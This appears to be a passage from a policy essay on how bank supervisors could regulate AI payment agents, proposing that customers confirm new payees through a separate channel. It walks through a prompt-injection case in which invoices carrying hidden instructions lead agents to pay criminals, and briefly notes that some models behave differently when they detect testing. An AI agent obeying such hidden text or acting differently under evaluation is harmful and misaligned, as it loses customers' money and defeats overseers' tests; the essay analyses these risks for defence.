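US supervisors have updated their login guidance every four to ten years, and a failure could spread through AI agents much faster than that. Suppose a criminal e-mails an invoice with hidden instructions to a million people. If 2% of them have an agent that reads their e-mail and pays bills, and 5% of those agents follow the instructions, 1,000 customers would pay the criminal. At $400 each, that is $400,000, possibly overnight, and the criminal could send the same invoice to another million people the next day.

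Shared models make this worse. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can affect every application built on it, and that even separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. Zhang points out that a bank with many different suppliers may still depend on the same few models behind them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks.

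In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. This holds for payments for now, because the largest US banks don't let outside agents move money. Once a bank allows them, though, change could come quickly, since a single app update could give millions of customers a payment agent. The paper also describes resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from failures, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. For a bank, resilience includes payment limits and an off switch, which it needs in place before a failure.

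Earlier warnings about bank logins were also mostly right. Felten and colleagues showed how fake websites worked, Schneier predicted that criminals would relay codes, and Nohl and Engel showed how to divert text messages. Criminals later used all three methods, though cases chosen with hindsight are weak evidence of how often warnings are right.

These cases are more useful for judging how much time a warning gives. Criminals relayed Citibank's codes 16 months after Schneier's essay, and the German text-message thefts came 25 months after the 2014 demonstrations. The gap for fake websites was probably several years. The 2005 login guidance came ten months after the FDIC's study. A supervisor who had started on the day of Schneier's essay and worked at that speed would have published guidance before the Citibank attack, but banks would still have been installing the controls.

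AI may shorten the warning further. In October 2026 attackers exploited the PHP flaws on decoy servers within five days of the fix. An observer who waits for losses before starting work could also mistake a quiet period for evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Engineers had given warnings, but the earlier successes helped others dismiss them.

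The last argument is that many harms from AI fall on third parties. Bengio and colleagues note that this gives companies too little reason to prevent them. If a bank's own agent sends a customer's money to a criminal, the customer is harmed by an agent they never chose to use. The objection is that customers who give their passwords to an outside assistant did choose to use one, and should accept the risk that comes with the convenience.

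Making customers bear the loss is fair for simple mistakes, since a customer who lets software pay bills can expect an occasional wrong amount. But the customer can't find out how often the agent follows instructions in hidden text, because the makers don't have to publish it. A small firm may also lose money because one employee connected an assistant to the company's account without asking the owner.

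### What counts as evidence

Governments regulating AI face the same choice as supervisors. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly, so governments may choose measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait.

Politicians have used the lack of evidence as a reason to hold back from regulating AI. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues, who quote both, think such a standard can be self-defeating, because without rules companies have little reason to produce the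 evidence. They also object that five of the 17 had industry ties the article did not disclose.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a company may do, from process rules, which govern how the company goes about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt a process rule, which produces the missing evidence at little cost. They propose 15 such measures for AI developers, including incident reports, outside risk assessments and documented shutdown procedures.

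Critics object that process rules would burden companies and lead to stricter rules. Proponents answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require, and that officials would adopt stricter rules only if the new information persuaded them to. The second answer is less reassuring to a bank, because its examiners could use its own records against it the following year.

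The two camps have since moved closer together. In 2025 the 17 researchers, with three others, recommended that governments speed up the production of evidence by requiring disclosure and monitoring harm after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, counts simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that policymakers set up reporting by the leading developers to generate evidence for researchers.

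Some critics think even this sequence is too slow. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to start with transparency laws and use what they learn to write tougher ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that he also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, which leaves no time for a second round of laws. Bank supervisors can avoid this problem by asking for reports on agents while they write a rule on payments, since the payment rule does not depend on what the reports show.

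Bengio and colleagues explain that benchmark results often fail to predict how a model behaves with real users, and that some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In one study, models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

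These limits affect proof of safety much more than proof of failure. A criminal may still find a text that fools an agent that has passed 1,000 tests, but one wrong payment in a fair test shows that the agent can pay the wrong account. The result is also easy to check, because the money either arrived or it did not. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable result and on open-ended ones, and theft from an account has a checkable result. A demonstration is therefore better evidence for requiring a control than a clean test is for removing one.

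### Five conditions for a rule

The arguments for waiting point to conditions that a demonstration should meet before it justifies a substantive rule:

- **Others can repeat it.** A tester with nothing to sell gets a similar result, including with new attacks.
- **It applies to systems in use.** The attack works on software that banks or their customers have, with its normal settings. This removes many false alarms.
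- **A workable control exists.** The testers run the attack again with the control in place, and it mostly fails.
- **The supervisor has the power to require the control.** An order to banks cannot repair a phone network or an AI model.
- **Someone bears the cost of inaction.** Above all, the people who would lose money are not the ones who could prevent the loss. If a bank pays for every theft, it already has a reason to act.

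The table applies these conditions to three earlier demonstrations.

| Condition | Breaking encryption with a quantum computer, 1994 | Fake websites, 1997 | Diverted text messages, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can repeat it | No, because nobody had built the machine | Yes | Yes |
| Applies to systems in use | Yes | Barely, since web banking was just beginning | Yes |
| A workable control exists | No standard replacement until 2024 | Yes, but devices for generating codes were expensive | Yes, codes from a device or an app |
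| Supervisor has the power | Yes | Yes | Yes over banks, no over phone companies |
| Someone bears the cost of inaction | Owners of data that must stay secret for decades | Few people yet | Customers and banks |

Only the text-message demonstration comes close to meeting all five conditions. A supervisor using them in December 2014 would have had 25 months to act before the German thefts. That is encouraging, but it is a single case, and it is easier to design conditions that fit a known outcome than conditions that predict a new one.

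### A worked example: confirming new payees

Suppose a university team hides instructions in invoices and gives them to a payment agent that is already on sale. The agent pays the attacker's account in 30 of 200 attempts, or 15%. With a sample of that size, the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%. A government laboratory then repeats the result with its own invoices, succeeding in 26 of 200 attempts, or 13%.

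Even a low success rate is a risk, because criminals can try again. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, ten invoices would fool the agent at least once about 80% of the time. In practice, an agent that resists one text often resists similar ones, so repeated attempts raise the odds less than this, as they did in the US AI Safety Institute's tests.

It is less clear whether the attack applies to systems in use. The laboratory tested a real product, but the largest US banks now forbid outside agents to move money. The attack would apply at a bank that admits payment agents or uses its own agent to pay suppliers. It may also apply where agents log in as the customer without the bank noticing.

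The proposed rule is that a person must confirm each new payee through a separate channel. It works as follows:

1. The agent reads the false invoice and tries to add the criminal's account as a payee.
2. The bank holds the payment, because the account has never received money from this customer.
3. The bank sends the customer's phone the amount, the account number and the name on the receiving account.
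4. The customer expected to pay an electricity company, sees a stranger's name and refuses.

The name matters because few customers know their electricity company's account number. If the bank displayed only the name the agent had typed in, the criminal could choose that name. The agent must also be unable to access the channel, which may rule out text messages.

The rule does not stop every loss. An agent can still pay $900 instead of $90 to a company the customer has paid before, and some customers will approve payments without reading the request. If one in five does, the rule cuts the attack's success rate from 15% to 3%.

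The rule would also take up customers' time. Suppose a bank has a million customers who use agents, and each adds six payees a year. If each confirmation takes 30 seconds, customers would spend 50,000 hours a year confirming payees, worth $1 million at $20 an hour, not counting the bank's own costs. If 500 customers a year would each lose $1,500 without the rule, and the rule prevented 80% of those losses, it would save $600,000, less than it costs. With 1,000 victims, it would save $1.2 million, more than the customers' time is worth.

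But agents that share a model can fail together, so losses in an average year are a poor guide to the risk. If one invoice fooled the agents of 2% of the customers in one night, those customers would lose $30 million. A one-in-twenty chance of such a night each year makes the expected annual loss $1.5 million, of which the rule would again prevent $1.2 million. A supervisor who looked only at ordinary fraud figures would reject a rule that the risk of a mass attack justifies.

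This rule has the advantage of applying to every new payee, so the bank does not need to detect agents or have power over their makers. The supervisor's power is the hardest condition to meet in the United States. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued in September that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely. But the OCC and FDIC rule of November 2026 ties the agencies' criticism of lawful practices to harm to the bank or the deposit insurance fund. When a customer's agent pays a criminal, the customer may bear the loss, and the bank's finances may not suffer.

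A US supervisor would therefore probably need a regulation, which could take a year or more, or a new law. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general wanted Congress to control AI agents more closely, after federal agencies had left the agents out of their guidance all year. The EU's payment codes already do much of what the rule would do.

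The last condition is easily met because the customer may well bear the loss. A bank that expects to pay nothing has little reason of its own to add a check that annoys customers.

On these assumptions, the demonstration would justify a confirmation rule wherever customers can use payment agents, but not a general ban on agents or a rule about which models they may run on.

### Other ways to use a demonstration

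A supervisor does not have to choose between a full rule and nothing. The table compares five designs, some of which work better together.

| Design | Nearest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule triggered by a test result | AI developers' "if-then" commitments | Companies can prepare for the test |
| Supervised tests of agents | CBEST | Slow, and does not reach customers' agents |
| Reports of near misses | US rule on reporting serious breaches within 36 hours | Banks fear what examiners will do with the reports |
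| Expiry dates | Sunset clauses in legislation | A good rule may lapse |
| Loss allocation | Singapore's rules on phishing losses | Banks may shut agents out |

A supervisor could announce in advance a rule that a test result would trigger. AI developers already make similar "if-then" commitments, promising certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a supervisor might announce that banks will have 90 days to start confirming new payees if two independent laboratories make a widely used payment agent pay the wrong account in more than 5% of 500 attempts. People who disagree about how dangerous agents will become can still agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

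A rule triggered by demonstrations would be weak if companies knew the test texts, because they could train their agents to resist those and little else. The US AI Safety Institute found that new attacks can succeed far more often than published ones, so the laboratories running the tests would have to keep writing new attacks. The supervisor would have to pay the laboratories in a way that did not depend on the result. The trigger should also be based on where the money went, since a threshold based on the model's size could soon go out of date.

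Supervisors could add agents to threat-led penetration tests like CBEST. Testers would send false invoices to a bank's own payment agent and see what it did, so there would be no doubt that the system was in use. But large banks undergo these tests only every few years, and a supplier may update the agent's model every month. A short, automatic test after each update would suit agents better, and the full test could be kept for the whole bank. Neither test would cover a customer's own assistant unless its maker agreed to take part.

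Banks could report near misses, meaning wrong payments that an agent tried to make and a control stopped. They could give the number, the causes and, if known, the model the agent used. These reports would help fill the biggest gap in the evidence, which is how often criminals try the attack. A reporting requirement is also a process rule, so it needs the least proof in advance.

Many banks may not be ready, since a study reported by Crosman found that most could not stop or report a failing AI model. There is also a conflict over who should see the reports. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare companies' safety records, because otherwise lawyers advise engineers not to write problems down. But a bank that expects its reports to be used in a lawsuit will probably define a near miss as narrowly as it can. A supervisor could instead collect the reports through examinations,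 whose records are confidential, and publish only totals. State examiners could do this too, because their umbrella group has already published AI questions, a list of documents to request and risk tiers, according to Pape.

Romano's remedy for badly informed laws is a "sunset", a date on which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) explains that this makes it easier to review a law after the urgency of the crisis has passed. Coffee's theory suggests that a useful rule may then lapse along with the bad ones, because by the time of the review the public has lost interest and the industry has not.

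A supervisor could avoid some of this by permanently requiring banks to prevent misdirected payments but letting the specific control, confirming payees, expire after three years. The supervisor would then have to test whether the control still worked and replace it if not. If the 2005 login guidance had carried the same time limit, supervisors would have had to review challenge questions and cookies in October 2008, 32 months before they downgraded them and soon after the first thefts from small businesses that Krebs's sources remembered.

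Legislators could also decide who pays for losses and let banks and AI companies choose their own controls. For example, the bank could bear the loss if it sent money to a new account without confirmation, and the agent's maker could bear it if the agent followed instructions hidden in text even though the bank had met its duties. The customer would bear only losses from ordinary mistakes. Singapore's phishing rules assign losses in a similar order.

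This design does not require anyone to predict the next attack, because whoever pays has a reason to look for it. It is harder to apply to AI, where, as Bengio and colleagues note, responsibility is spread across model developers, application makers and users. Each may blame the others for a wrong payment. A bank that faces the bill may also refuse to admit agents at all, both to avoid liability and to protect its cheap deposits. A legislator who wanted customers to be able to use agents would have to pair the bank's liability with a duty to admit agents that meet a published standard.
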